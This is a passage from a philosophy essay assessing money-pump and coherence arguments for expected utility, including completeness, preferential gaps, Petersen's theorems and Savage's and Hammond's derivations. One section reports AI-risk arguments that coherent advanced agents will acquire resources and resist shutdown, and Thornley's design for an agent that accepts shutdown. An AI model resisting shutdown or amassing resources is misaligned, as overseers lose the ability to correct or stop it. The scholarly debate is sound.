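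Gustafsson describes a rule, stochastic leximin, that ranks lotteries by their chance of the worst outcome and breaks ties by the chance of the next worst. If the agent's ranking of outcomes is complete and transitive, the rule satisfies the other three axioms and violates continuity, yet no trader can lead someone who follows it to a sure loss. So the case for continuity has to rest on how strange it is to violate it, rather than on dominated plans. Someone who pays a dollar to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of death could still be maximising expected utility, if death is a trillion times as bad for her as losing the dollar. She violates continuity only if she would pay the dollar however small the chance. Gustafsson grants that an infinite difference in value might justify this, and regards his argument as compelling only where rationality doesn't allow such differences.

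The axioms depend on one another as follows:

| Conclusion | Axioms it assumes | Further premise about preferences |
|---|---|---|
| No strict cycles | None | None |
| Completeness | None | Insensitivity to small costs works both ways |
| Transitivity | Completeness | A small cost breaks any tie, or the sure-thing principle |
| Independence (no reversals) | None | None |
| Independence (full axiom) | Completeness, transitivity | Stochastic dominance |
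| Continuity | Completeness, transitivity, independence | No fixed payment for a vanishing chance |

If the argument for completeness fails, the arguments against strict cycles and reversals still hold, but the arguments for the other conclusions are missing a premise. Ruling out strict cycles and reversals is not enough to show that the agent has a utility function.

### Keeping to a plan

Edward McClennen's answer to money pumps is resolute choice. The agent adopts the best plan at the start and carries it out, even where she would otherwise have chosen differently. The ticket holder decides to refuse both offers. When she rolls a 3 and the trader offers her the sure million, she keeps her coin toss. Her plan gives her the 1/3 chance of $3 million that she wanted, and she pays nothing.

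Gustafsson asks what this would involve and finds several possibilities:

- **She acts against her preference.** If she prefers the sure million, all things considered, he thinks it is irrational to refuse it. The plan looked attractive because it was better than what she would have got without one, but that is no longer the choice in front of her.
- **She changes her preference to fit the plan.** Then she has given up the preferences under attack, so "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments".
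- **She makes herself unable to deviate.** That is an extra option, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, and the original tree doesn't include it. If the tree did include it, the trader could arrange for it to cost too much.
- **She cares about keeping to plans.** Then the outcomes should mention this, and she is choosing between the million with a broken plan and the coin toss with an intact one. Gustafsson calls it irrational to care about a plan for its own sake once the reasons for adopting it have gone.

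A weaker policy, keeping to the plan unless she prefers something else, doesn't help here. It matters for completeness.

Mark Machina defends something like the last item on the list. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to simply choosing. After the coin selects Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat, though she had no such preference before the toss. Her preference now depends on what might have happened but didn't, which seems perfectly reasonable. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it to her without one. He doesn't let the ticket holder count the risk she has survived as part of her outcome in the same way, and treats that risk as a sunk cost.

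Gustafsson draws this line with the principle that two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Some such limit is necessary because, as with the Allais choices, finer descriptions of the outcomes could otherwise excuse any violation. But the principle requires a judgement about what people may rationally care about, and Gustafsson acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory. In a forum exchange, he says that his case has two parts, a pump that relies on separability and a separate defence of separability, and that it is the defence that rules out his critic's policy. I think that is accurate, and it means the pump for independence is weaker than it first appears. It shows that an agent who combines separability with a reversal can be exploited, but someone who thinks that past risks can matter will give up separability.

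Resolute choice is less convincing as a defence of cycles. The ticket holder can rank her plans from best to worst and only has to carry out the best one. The coffee drinker with circular tastes has no best plan, because for each cup there is another she prefers. She can still resolve never to pay for what she already has, but her preferences don't determine which cup she should end up with.

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, questions the formalism without defending cyclic preferences. Its title is a little unfair to Gustafsson, because an agent who accepts separability may remember everything and use it to predict what she will do next. She can't, however, treat a lost opportunity as a reason to choose differently now. The usual advice to ignore sunk costs supports this restriction in many cases, but the dispute is over whether that advice extends to risks the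 agent has already run.

### Outcomes that can't recur

In each of these trees, the same outcome must appear in more than one place. Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, doubts that this is always possible. He wants an argument for expected utility that makes no assumptions about what the agent cares about. An outcome must then include everything that matters to her, which may include how she reached it. If she cares about having kept a promise, or about which offers she turned down, the outcome fixes part of the tree and can't appear at a different point in it. The representation theorem has a similar problem, because it assumes preferences over arbitrary lotteries, and some lotteries over such outcomes may make no sense.

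Gustafsson had considered a case like this from John Broome. Someone prefers staying home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. He also prefers mountaineering to staying home when those are his only options, because staying home would then be cowardly. If we treat "home, when the alternative was Rome" as a separate outcome, no one can offer him a choice between it and mountaineering, so no trader can complete the pump. Gustafsson replies that what the agent may rationally care about is the cowardice, so we should describe the outcome as staying home without being a coward, which could appear anywhere in a decision tree. This works for Broome's case, but it again restricts what the agent may care about, which Schwarz wants to avoid.

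*A confusion about preference orderings* argues that someone's preferences must concern final results for a money pump to show that she ends up with a result she likes less than what she started with. If she expects to be able to trade again, she may simply be in a state that she will later pay to leave, which need not be irrational.

Schwarz proposes to repair the argument by testing the rule of choice on a simpler agent. Philosophers already do this with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes of money. They stipulate that the chooser wants only money, and if a rule fails for that person, they reject it for everyone. Schwarz considers an agent who always prefers more wealth to less and is indifferent between any two worlds in which her wealth is the same. Sums of money can appear anywhere in a decision tree, so the money pumps apply to her. If she violates the axioms,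 she will lose money she could have kept in some situation. So she should obey them, and by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem she then ranks lotteries over money by the expected value of some utility function. Schwarz tentatively thinks that this function correctly represents her desires.

The last step appeals to simplicity and isn't a proof. Any general rule that covers all agents must agree with expected utility for this agent. Many rules could do that, and Schwarz suggests that expected utility is the simplest.

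The stipulation that the agent wants only money also helps Gustafsson, because such an agent doesn't care about keeping to plans for their own sake. But the test is whether a rule avoids needless losses of money, and the resolute rule also passes. An agent who ranks her plans at the start in a way that respects dominance, and carries out the best one, will never pay for something she could have kept, even if her ranking violates independence.

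## Whether an agent needs a preference between every two options

Most of Gustafsson's case for expected utility depends on completeness, which Bradley rejects as a requirement of rationality. The requirement to avoid dominated options supports completeness only if being unable to compare some options will lead an agent to a worse result than she could have had.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

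An agent who prefers neither X nor Y either is indifferent between them or has a preferential gap. Indifference means that X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X. A preferential gap, written X ∥ Y, means that neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X. Completeness allows indifference but rules out preferential gaps.

A slight improvement to one option can distinguish indifference from a gap in preference. Suppose someone can have either of two pots, each holding ten dollar bills. She is indifferent, so adding a dollar to one pot makes her prefer it, and removing a dollar makes her prefer the other. Now suppose she can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she still prefers neither when someone adds a dollar to the egg, she has a gap. She does notice the dollar, since she would always take the egg with it over the egg without it, so we can't explain the gap as rough indifference and a dollar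 too small to notice.

Gustafsson includes this insensitivity in his definition of a gap. Otherwise, we could replace every case of indifference in an expected-utility maximiser with a gap without having to change the agent's behaviour, so completeness would make no practical difference.

An agent who has to choose between the egg and the album may still have a gap in her preferences, because people pick arbitrarily between options they can't compare as well as between options they like equally. Even if she takes the egg on Monday and the album on Tuesday, we can't tell whether she is indifferent or has a gap. We would have to see what she does when the egg comes with a dollar. Someone who was indifferent would now take the egg every time, while someone with a gap might still take the album.

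Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one compared them, so an agent can have preferences between options she has never thought about comparing. Similarly, a calculator has a method for finding the sum of any two numbers, though it doesn't store every sum. Completeness requires only that an agent have a method like this for ranking options. She has a gap only if she would rank neither option at least as high as the other if she compared them.

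Gaps in preference interfere with the usual way of measuring utility. In an example of Robert Aumann's, someone prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely. There may be no exact probability at which she is indifferent, only a range over which she has no preference. The traveller who ranked Bangkok between Cardiff and Amsterdam got her utility for Bangkok from one such exact probability, so if she had only a range, she could not assign Bangkok a single number this way.

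We can represent her with a set of utility functions instead. Under expected multi-utility, one lottery is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024) apply this view to population ethics in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* Imprecise credences produce gaps in preference in a similar way. Nau (2006) drops completeness in *The shape of incomplete preferences* and obtains sets of probabilities and utilities together.

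### A loss that her preferences permit

In 1997, Ruth Chang suggested the simplest money pump against gaps. The woman owns the egg (A), and a trader offers to swap it for the album (B). If she accepts, he will offer to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. Accepting that offer too would leave her with A−, the egg and one dollar less. She knows about both offers in advance.

| What she does | What she ends up with |
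|---|---|
| Refuses the first swap | A: the egg |
| Accepts the first swap and refuses the second | B: the album |
| Accepts both swaps | A−: the egg, less $1 |

She doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so her preferences permit the first swap. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg less a dollar, so they permit the second. If she makes both swaps, she has followed a dominated plan, because she could have kept the egg and the dollar.

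But the owner of the egg can refuse either offer without giving up anything she prefers, so her preferences never require her to swap. The coffee drinker with circular tastes, by contrast, had to pay, given her preferences and her foresight. Gustafsson calls a pump like the egg owner's non-forcing and grants that it is a poor way to exploit anyone. The trader may end up with an egg in place of an album. Elga's agent with imprecise credences was in much the same position, since she was allowed to refuse both of his bets but didn't have to.

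### Thornley's policy

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down, which makes this loss impossible. When the woman swaps the egg for the album, she turns down the egg. Trading back would leave her with the egg and a dollar less, which is worse than the egg alone, so she keeps the album.

Thornley also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against her preferences. His proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows in advance which trades she will be offered, and that she can use backward induction.

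Suppose she can take X or go on to a choice between Y and Z, and she goes on.

1. At least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. Otherwise she would have foreseen that going on could only leave her worse off, and would have taken X.
2. The policy conflicts with her preferences only if it forbids the option she prefers. Suppose it forbids Y, because X ≻ Y, and she prefers Y to Z.
3. Then X ≻ Y ≻ Z, so by transitivity X ≻ Z.
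4. Y and Z are now both worse than X, which contradicts the first step.

Thornley says that the proof extends easily to longer sequences. It does, but the agent must also use the policy to decide whether to go on. Suppose she can first take the egg or go on, then take the album or go on, and finally choose between the egg less a dollar and the album less a dollar. If she passes up both the egg and the album, the policy forbids both remaining options, because each is worse than something she has turned down. If she looks ahead, she can avoid this by taking the album at the second step. This doesn't go against her preferences either, because neither later option is better than the album.

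### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson asks which of the two swaps was the mistake. Making both is irrational, because the agent ends up paying for something she could have kept. He assumes that if a sequence of choices is irrational and the preferences behind it are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational. By separability, the second swap wasn't irrational, because she was then choosing between the album and the egg less a dollar, and she preferred neither. So the first swap was the mistake. He also assumes that whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact do afterwards. The first swap is therefore irrational even if she goes on to keep the album.

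This gives him a rule of precaution. Suppose an agent can take X now or go on to a choice between a slightly worse version of X and some other option. Unless she prefers the other option to the worse version of X, she should take X now. The rule saves the woman from Chang's pump, but it makes her pay in a longer one. She again starts with the egg:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
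| 1. Pay $1, and the trader leaves | the egg, less $1 | She gets offer 2 |
| 2. Pay $2, and the trader leaves | the egg, less $2 | She gets offer 3 |
| 3. Swap the egg for the album | the album | She gets offer 4 |
| 4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1 | the album, less $1 | the egg |

At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse, since she prefers neither result to the other. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the album less a dollar, so precaution requires her to take the album. At the second offer, she is in effect choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and again might accept or refuse. Accepting the first offer gives her the egg less $1. Given how she would choose later, refusing it could leave her with the egg less $2 and can't lead to anything she prefers to the egg less $1. So she pays the dollar, although she could have kept the egg without paying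 by refusing every offer.

Besides the assumptions about separability and irrational sequences, the argument requires insensitivity to small costs to be symmetric. If taking a dollar from the egg doesn't settle the comparison with the album, attaching some small cost to the album must also fail to settle it. Gustafsson reasons that whatever makes the comparison puzzling should do so equally from either side.

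An agent who follows Thornley's policy can plan to refuse all four offers, and she has no incentive to abandon the plan along the way. She has no preference for the album at the third offer, and at the fourth the policy stops her from paying for the album she has just turned down for free. The policy has a small gap, though. It allows her to pay a dollar at the first offer if she expects to take the album at the third, because she hasn't yet turned anything down. To rule out that payment, she has to compare whole plans at the start, and the plan of refusing everything is better than paying.

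Gustafsson discusses an older policy of this kind, due to Rabinowicz, on which an agent follows the plan she has adopted as long as she doesn't prefer to deviate. He objects that the policy makes her choice depend on the past, and the objection applies equally to Thornley's policy. At the fourth offer, the only thing wrong with the album less a dollar is that she could have had the album for free one step earlier. That lost opportunity is now a sunk cost, and since she doesn't prefer the egg, it is hard to see why paying for the album would be irrational.

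This is true, but the dependence is much milder than in resolute choice. The holder of the die ticket could keep to her plan only by refusing a sure million she had come to prefer, whereas the owner of the egg never refuses anything she prefers. She has to choose somehow, and few people would object if she tossed a coin. Gustafsson himself accepts that following such a policy doesn't violate separability, though the claim that rationality requires it does.

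Gustafsson replies that the argument for precaution doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do, so it applies even if she is certain that she will keep the album. This looks like the weakest point of his case. An agent who swaps the egg for the album, knowing she will refuse the second offer, and then does refuse it has lost nothing, but by his argument her first swap was irrational. In the longer sequence, the same argument requires her to pay a dollar that she could have kept by trusting her own policy.

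### Petersen's theorems

Thornley hopes to design an artificial agent that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button, and his design relies on preferential gaps. If gaps led to dominated plans, such an agent would waste resources and perhaps be useless. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, set out to show that gaps need not lead to dominated plans.

He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never happens to accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. An invulnerable agent is both. Instead of transitivity, he assumes the weaker condition that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict preference.

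Under his rule for choosing, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent first eliminates every plan that is now worse than another, and then any plan it likes exactly as much as an eliminated one. The remaining plans are acceptable, and the agent may follow any of them that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point. The past therefore matters only as a tie-breaker, as in Thornley's policy, but the agent compares plans instead of single options.

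The main results are these:

- When the agent is certain what its choices will lead to, its preferences can't force it into a sure loss, even if it never looks ahead.
- If it looks ahead and reconsiders its plans at each step by this rule, it never ends up with something worse than another result it could have planned for. This also holds under uncertainty, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
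- If it uses backward induction together with the rule, the guarantee holds even without that restriction on probabilities.

Backward induction is not enough without the tie-breaker, which refers to the past. Petersen proves that an agent who only eliminates inferior options at each step can still miss a sure gain.

A further worry is that an agent following this rule would restrict its later choices each time it turned something down, and so might gradually come to behave like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen, writing this part with Eric Chen, compares such an agent with a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. Both plans were permissible at the start, and the mule is carrying out one of them.

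One reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this only moves the problem to the beginning, because if the agent picks a complete plan before it acts, all the narrowing happens at once. The objection has some force if the agent's later choices must remain open, as Thornley's design may require. It doesn't affect the result about dominance, because the agent could have picked a different plan without loss.

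The mule argument doesn't cover an agent that meets choices it had never considered. For such cases without chance events, Petersen proves that the agent's preferences don't become any more complete in practice if no new options appear. If new options do appear, its preferences can become more complete only up to a permanent limit set by the number of mutually incomparable options, so some gaps remain however many choices the agent faces.

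### Negative Dominance

Another argument against gaps uses a principle about lotteries rather than sequences of trades. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) introduced Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Agents with complete preferences satisfy this principle in ordinary cases. Lederman proved that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, Negative Dominance conflicts with the independence axiom.

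Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give an example that makes the conflict easy to see. A new employee can have a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of vacation, or toss a coin between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. Suppose she can't say exactly how much a day of vacation is worth to her, but would put it somewhere between $1,000 and $4,000. Here is the total value of each package at the two ends of that range:

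| Value of a day | Plain package | 55-day package | 5-day package | Average of the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $195,000 | $155,000 | $205,000 | $180,000 |
| $4,000 | $300,000 | $320,000 | $220,000 | $270,000 |

She has a gap between the plain package and each of the others, because the ranking changes from one row to the other. Yet the plain package offers $10,000 more than the coin toss's average salary and five more days than its average vacation. If she values money and days linearly, she should surely prefer the plain package to the coin toss, but that preference violates Negative Dominance.

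Francis and Gustafsson conclude that Negative Dominance is false if gaps are permissible. An agent who follows it cares too much about whether one outcome is better overall, and too little about the salary and vacation that make outcomes better or worse. They seem right about this case. The employee also doesn't choose a dominated option when she takes the plain package, so even someone who accepts Negative Dominance can't say that she has lost anything because of her gap.

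Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use the principle in an argument about what is good for people. Suppose that the life of an artist and the life of a banker are incomparable for Patricia and for her neighbour, and that a small raise for the artist doesn't change this. A coin toss decides their lives in one of two ways:

| | First lottery, heads | First lottery, tails | Second lottery, heads | Second lottery, tails |
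|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patricia | artist | banker | artist with a raise | banker |
| Neighbour | banker | artist | artist with a raise | banker |

In both lotteries, each person has an even chance of either career, but in the second the artist's career comes with a small raise. The second lottery therefore gives each person a stochastically dominant prospect, so it must be better overall by a principle the paper calls Personal Good. The first lottery always makes one person an artist and the other a banker, while the second makes both artists with the raise or both bankers. Each outcome of the second is incomparable with each outcome of the first, so by Negative Dominance the second lottery can't be better. Given some mild background assumptions, then, Personal Good, Negative Dominance and the claim that some lives are incomparable can't all be true.

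The three authors disagree about which to give up. Spears rejects incomparability, Lederman now rejects Negative Dominance, and Tarsney rejects Personal Good. Of these, Personal Good is the easiest to doubt for reasons that have no special connection with gaps, because egalitarians may prefer a lottery that guarantees equality to one that gives everybody slightly better chances. But Tarsney and colleagues think that giving up Negative Dominance is the most natural choice for someone who wants to keep gaps.

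Some defenders of gaps can't reject Negative Dominance, because they accept a stronger principle that implies it. Miriam Schoenfield, Adam Bales and colleagues, and Ryan Doody hold that one gamble can't be better than another if it doesn't yield a better outcome in any state. This principle is a form of deference to a better-informed self. If you know that you wouldn't prefer the first gamble's outcome once you saw how the coin landed, you needn't prefer that gamble now.

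Caspar Hare devised the case in which this view conflicts with stochastic dominance. In Francis and Gustafsson's version, someone has a gap between careers as a lawyer and a poet, and an extra dollar a year doesn't settle it:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Without the dollar | lawyer | poet |
| With the dollar | poet, plus $1 | lawyer, plus $1 |

The second gamble gives her the same chance of each career as the first, plus a dollar, so it stochastically dominates the first. But however the coin lands, she won't prefer what the second gamble gives her to what the first would have given her. Francis and Gustafsson side with stochastic dominance. The chance of fulfilling work is the same in both gambles and the second pays more, so the second is at least as good in every respect she cares about.

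They also show that we can't fix the matter by treating gaps as ties in a statewise comparison. On that proposal, she should prefer one gamble to another if it is better in some state and worse in none. Take three equally probable states, and let A be the lawyer's career, A+ the same career with an extra dollar, and B the poet's:

| | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | A+ | B | A |
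| Second gamble | A | A+ | B |
| Third gamble | B | A | A+ |

The first gamble has a better outcome than the second in the first state, and the agent has a preferential gap between their outcomes in each of the other two states. The second gamble compares with the third in the same way, and so does the third with the first. If statewise dominance required only that an option be not worse in every state and better in at least one, each gamble would dominate the next in a cycle. Dominance must therefore require an option to be at least as good in every state, which is equivalent to "not worse" only if the agent's preferences are complete.

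Defenders who regard gaps as indeterminacy between several complete rankings are in a better position, because they can replace Negative Dominance with the requirement that, on every admissible complete ranking, some outcome of the better lottery beats some outcome of the other. The careers of Patricia and her neighbour meet this requirement. Two artists with raises are better than one artist and one banker on any ranking that puts the artist's life at least as high as the banker's, and two bankers are better on any ranking that puts the banker's life higher. One of these comparisons therefore definitely holds, although it is indeterminate which.

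### The dispute over coherence theorems

Outside academic philosophy, much of the argument over completeness concerns advanced artificial agents. Omohundro argued in 2007 that an agent can avoid vulnerabilities, meaning ways of losing resources without benefit, only if it maximises expected utility. Yudkowsky argued similarly in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that if we can't describe an agent's behaviour by consistent probabilities and utilities, we should be able to find a dominated strategy that it follows. Writers on AI risk added that sufficiently advanced agents won't follow dominated strategies, and concluded that such agents will maximise expected utility. They expected these agents to pursue goals, acquire resources and resist being shut down.

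Thornley denies that any theorem supports the first step. Representation theorems aren't about dominated strategies, Dutch book theorems constrain only credences, and the complete class theorem assumes complete preferences. He thinks Omohundro overlooked completeness too, and so treated the absence of cycles as if it guaranteed a full ranking. The remaining arguments are money pumps, and their conclusions depend on premises, such as separability, that an artificial agent may not satisfy.

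He also distinguishes Gustafsson's claim that rationality requires complete preferences from the prediction that advanced agents will in fact have them. The argument about AI depends on the prediction. An agent that follows Thornley's policy loses nothing by having gaps in its preferences, so a wish to avoid losses gives it no reason to fill them, whatever philosophers conclude about sunk costs.

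One critic replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent assigns to every pair of worlds the amount it would pay to move from one to the other, where a negative amount means someone would have to pay the agent to move. If it would pay to move from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, then it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first. Otherwise a trader could profit by moving it around the cycle. This is a theorem about avoiding exploitation, so in one sense coherence theorems exist.

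Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it only rules out certain cycles and doesn't give the agent a utility function. The proof also assumes completeness, as its author acknowledged, because the agent has a price for every pair of worlds. The critic then granted that no theorem derives expected utility from avoiding dominated strategies alone. But he found Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem odd, because any plain English summary of mathematics leaves out some assumptions. He thought the serious question was why an AI system should have goals at all, and that coherence arguments can't answer it.

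So these two hardly disagree on the substance. Thornley is right that the unqualified claim is false, and the assumption of completeness is too controversial to leave out of a summary.

Others have defended the claim itself. In 2019, John Wentworth wrote that an agent that refuses to trade between anchovy and mushroom pizza in either direction need not follow a dominated strategy, although no utility function over toppings describes it. Wentworth and Lorell reversed this position in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), arguing that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. Petersen wrote his theorems partly in response. Under the conditions he states, an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid every dominated plan, so incomplete preferences don't in general imply a dominated strategy.

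A more modest claim is that for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, one could build a similarly capable agent with complete preferences, which would often be simpler because it wouldn't need a special rule about the past. That may be true, and may matter for predicting what developers will build. But the other agent's simplicity is no reason to think that the agent with gaps will do worse.

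More recent work has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. Francis and Gustafsson say it is "far from clear" whether incomplete preferences are rationally permissible, but they acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, the 2026 post with the leader and her successor, requires the leader's choices to depend only on the lotteries available to her. An agent that follows Thornley's policy violates this condition, because it may take the egg less a dollar only if it has never turned down the egg.

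## Attempts to derive everything in one proof

Even if we grant that an agent should have complete preferences, the arguments for probability and expected utility still rely on each other. A Dutch book argument derives probabilities from the prices an agent puts on tickets, but adding up those prices makes sense only if the payoffs behave like utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives utilities, but assumes the probabilities in its lotteries. Someone who doubts both probability and utility can therefore reject each argument for depending on the other. Several authors have tried to avoid this circularity by deriving both from one set of premises.

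### Savage's theorem

Savage's theorem of 1954 is the usual benchmark, because it takes neither probabilities nor utilities as given. Its only materials are states, outcomes and an agent's preferences among options, and every way of assigning outcomes to states counts as an option. Savage places seven conditions on these preferences:

| Axiom | What it requires | A form of dominance? |
|---|---|---|
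| 1 | Preferences among options are complete and transitive. | No |
| 2 | If two options yield the same outcomes outside an event, those shared outcomes make no difference to which is better. | No |
| 3 | Replacing an outcome with a better one throughout an event makes an option better, unless the event is null. | Yes |
| 4 | Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. | No |
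| 5 | The agent prefers some outcome to some other. | No |
| 6 | If A ≻ B, the states divide into finitely many events so small that changing A or B to any given outcome on one of them leaves A ≻ B. | No |
| 7 | If A is at least as good as every outcome that B might yield, A is at least as good as B. | In part |

Savage defines probability through preferences among bets. One event is more probable than another for an agent if she would rather have a prize depend on the first than on the second. The fourth axiom ensures that this preference doesn't depend on the size of the prize, and the sixth lets her divide the states as finely as she likes. If she divides them into 1,000 equally probable events, and finds rain more probable than 300 of these together but less probable than 301, her probability of rain is between 0.300 and 0.301. Savage then proves that she must be indifferent between options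 that give her the same chances of the same outcomes. He can therefore treat options as lotteries and construct utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

Applying the third axiom to one event after another yields statewise dominance for options with finitely many outcomes. The seventh axiom resembles dominance, but it compares one option as a whole with the other's separate outcomes, and Savage needs it only when there are infinitely many outcomes. His proof relies far more on the second axiom, his version of the sure-thing principle. People with the usual Allais preferences violate the second axiom but satisfy the third, so accepting dominance gives them no reason to accept Savage's conclusion.

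The third axiom also assumes that the agent ranks outcomes the same way in every state, yet an umbrella is better than sunglasses in the rain and worse in the sun. Savage can answer that the real outcomes are things like staying dry, but the choice of description affects the probabilities. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *State-dependent utilities* that the probability function in such theorems is unique only relative to a choice of which outcomes count as constant.

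For example, suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 200 yen next year. An agent values small sums in proportion to their size in dollars, and she likes a ticket that pays $1 in the first state as much as one that pays $1 in the second. If we treat a dollar as the same outcome in both states, her probabilities are 1/2 and 1/2. But 200 yen will buy $2 in the first state and only $1 in the second, so she values a ticket for 200 yen twice as much if it pays in the first state. If we treat 200 yen as the same outcome in both states, her probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Both descriptions fit all her preferences. *Expected Utility in 3D* argues that if beliefs may also vary with the option chosen, there are infinitely many further representations, and that the standard axioms therefore don't provide a satisfactory way to measure belief from behaviour.

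### Hammond's decision trees

Savage assumes the sure-thing principle. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived a form of it, along with a preference ordering and the independence axiom, from conditions on how an agent behaves in decision trees. Each branching point in these trees is a choice, a chance event with known probabilities, or an uncertain event with no probabilities attached. Each path through a tree ends in a consequence. A rule of behaviour marks at least one move as acceptable at every choice.

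Hammond, in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, reviews the results in order. They have three premises:

- Which consequences the rule leads to depends only on which ones the agent can attain, and not on the shape of the tree. Hammond calls this consequentialism.
- At any point in a tree, the agent treats what remains as she would treat a new tree.
- The rule covers every finite tree that one can build from the consequences.

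The diner with circular tastes shows how an ordering follows. He prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. When all three are available, he must find at least one acceptable. Suppose it is onion. Now let him first choose between taking pineapple and going on to a choice between onion and mushroom. If he goes on, he takes mushroom, so he never ends up with onion. Consequentialism forbids this difference, because both trees offer the same three slices. The same argument applies if he finds pineapple or mushroom acceptable, using a tree that leaves a different pair until last. A similar argument rules out violations of transitivity that involve indifference.

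For independence, suppose that with probability p the agent will choose between A and B, and that otherwise she gets C. If she gets to choose, she does what she would have done with only A and B on offer. Suppose she takes A. The tree then leads to the mixture pA + (1−p)C, so she must also take that mixture when choosing directly between it and pB + (1−p)C. Replacing the chance event with an uncertain one gives an argument for the sure-thing principle.

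Hammond excludes chances of zero. If independence held for p = 0, both mixtures would be C, and the agent would have to be indifferent between any A and B. His sure-thing principle is also stricter than Savage's, because it allows no null events. If the agent prefers A to B given an event, replacing B with A in that event must always make an option better, so every state has a positive probability.

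The ordering is complete because the rule always accepts something. A reader of *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a 2026 post that summarises the theorem, objected that this shows only that we can represent an agent's behaviour as if she had complete preferences, not that she should have them when she compares her options. That is fair, but the theorem still excludes the behaviour typical of preferential gaps. The woman with the Fabergé egg finds both the egg and the album acceptable when they are her only options, and still does when the egg comes with a dollar less. If acceptability is transitive, she must then accept the egg with a dollar less when she could have the egg without losing the dollar, which she would never do. Thornley's policy helps her avoid dominated options by making her choices depend on what she has turned down, but the second premise forbids that.

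These premises don't yet yield expected utility. Hammond adds continuity, meaning that acceptable choices vary continuously with the known probabilities, to obtain a utility function. To get subjective probabilities as well, he assumes that preferences among consequences don't depend on the state, and that it doesn't matter whether a lottery takes place before or after an uncertain event. His proof therefore derives probabilities for uncertain events, but it starts with known probabilities for chance events.

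### Predictable regret

Hammond's (2022) *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* restates the argument and borrows an example from Savage. A man about to buy a car for $2,134.56 considers ordering it with a radio, for a total of $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. He then realises that if he already owned the car, he wouldn't pay $93.85 for a radio. Hammond's notion of regret covers mistakes like this one, which the agent could have recognised in advance, but not bad luck after a sensible gamble.

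In Hammond's framework, some consequences in any finite set of attainable consequences may be regrettable, but never all of them. For each event, the agent has a preference relation that determines which of two consequences, if either, is regrettable when the choice is between them. Hammond calls the family of these relations prerational if some rule of behaviour, in every decision tree and from every point in it, leads to exactly the attainable consequences that are not regrettable. He proves that a family is prerational if and only if each relation is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, and the relations together satisfy his strict sure-thing principle.

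The new definition combines the old premises. What counts as regrettable depends only on what the agent can still attain, and the same standard applies at every later point. Continuity remains a separate assumption, since an agent who follows stochastic leximin is prerational but has no ordinary utility function. Hammond's *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* also extends the 1988 argument to probabilities that can be infinitesimal and obtains a lexicographic version of expected utility, in which later criteria only break ties.

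The 2022 paper also makes clear where the probabilities come from. With continuity, and at least three consequences in each state that the agent ranks strictly, Hammond obtains a function v(s, y) for the value of consequence y in state s. The agent ranks options by the sum of these values across states, and this sum contains no separate probabilities. He then assumes that a single preference relation governs consequences in all states, even if some consequences are possible only in certain states. This is meant to cover cases such as fatal accidents, where the usual assumption that every consequence can occur in every state is unrealistic. It follows that

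v(s, y) = αₛ + ρₛ · u(y),

with each ρₛ positive. The probability of state s is ρₛ divided by the total of these weights. So the probabilities measure how much a given difference in utility counts in each state, and they depend on the assumption that such differences are comparable across states.

The die-ticket holder from the argument for independence shows how a critic can resist both versions. If she plans to toss the coin for $3 million after a good roll and keeps to her plan, she refuses a sure million that she would take in a new tree, which violates the second premise. If she takes the million, she follows a course in the tree that she would have rejected in a direct choice, which violates the first. Hammond proves that she must give up one of these premises. But neither premise is a form of dominance, and keeping to her plan doesn't give her a dominated result.

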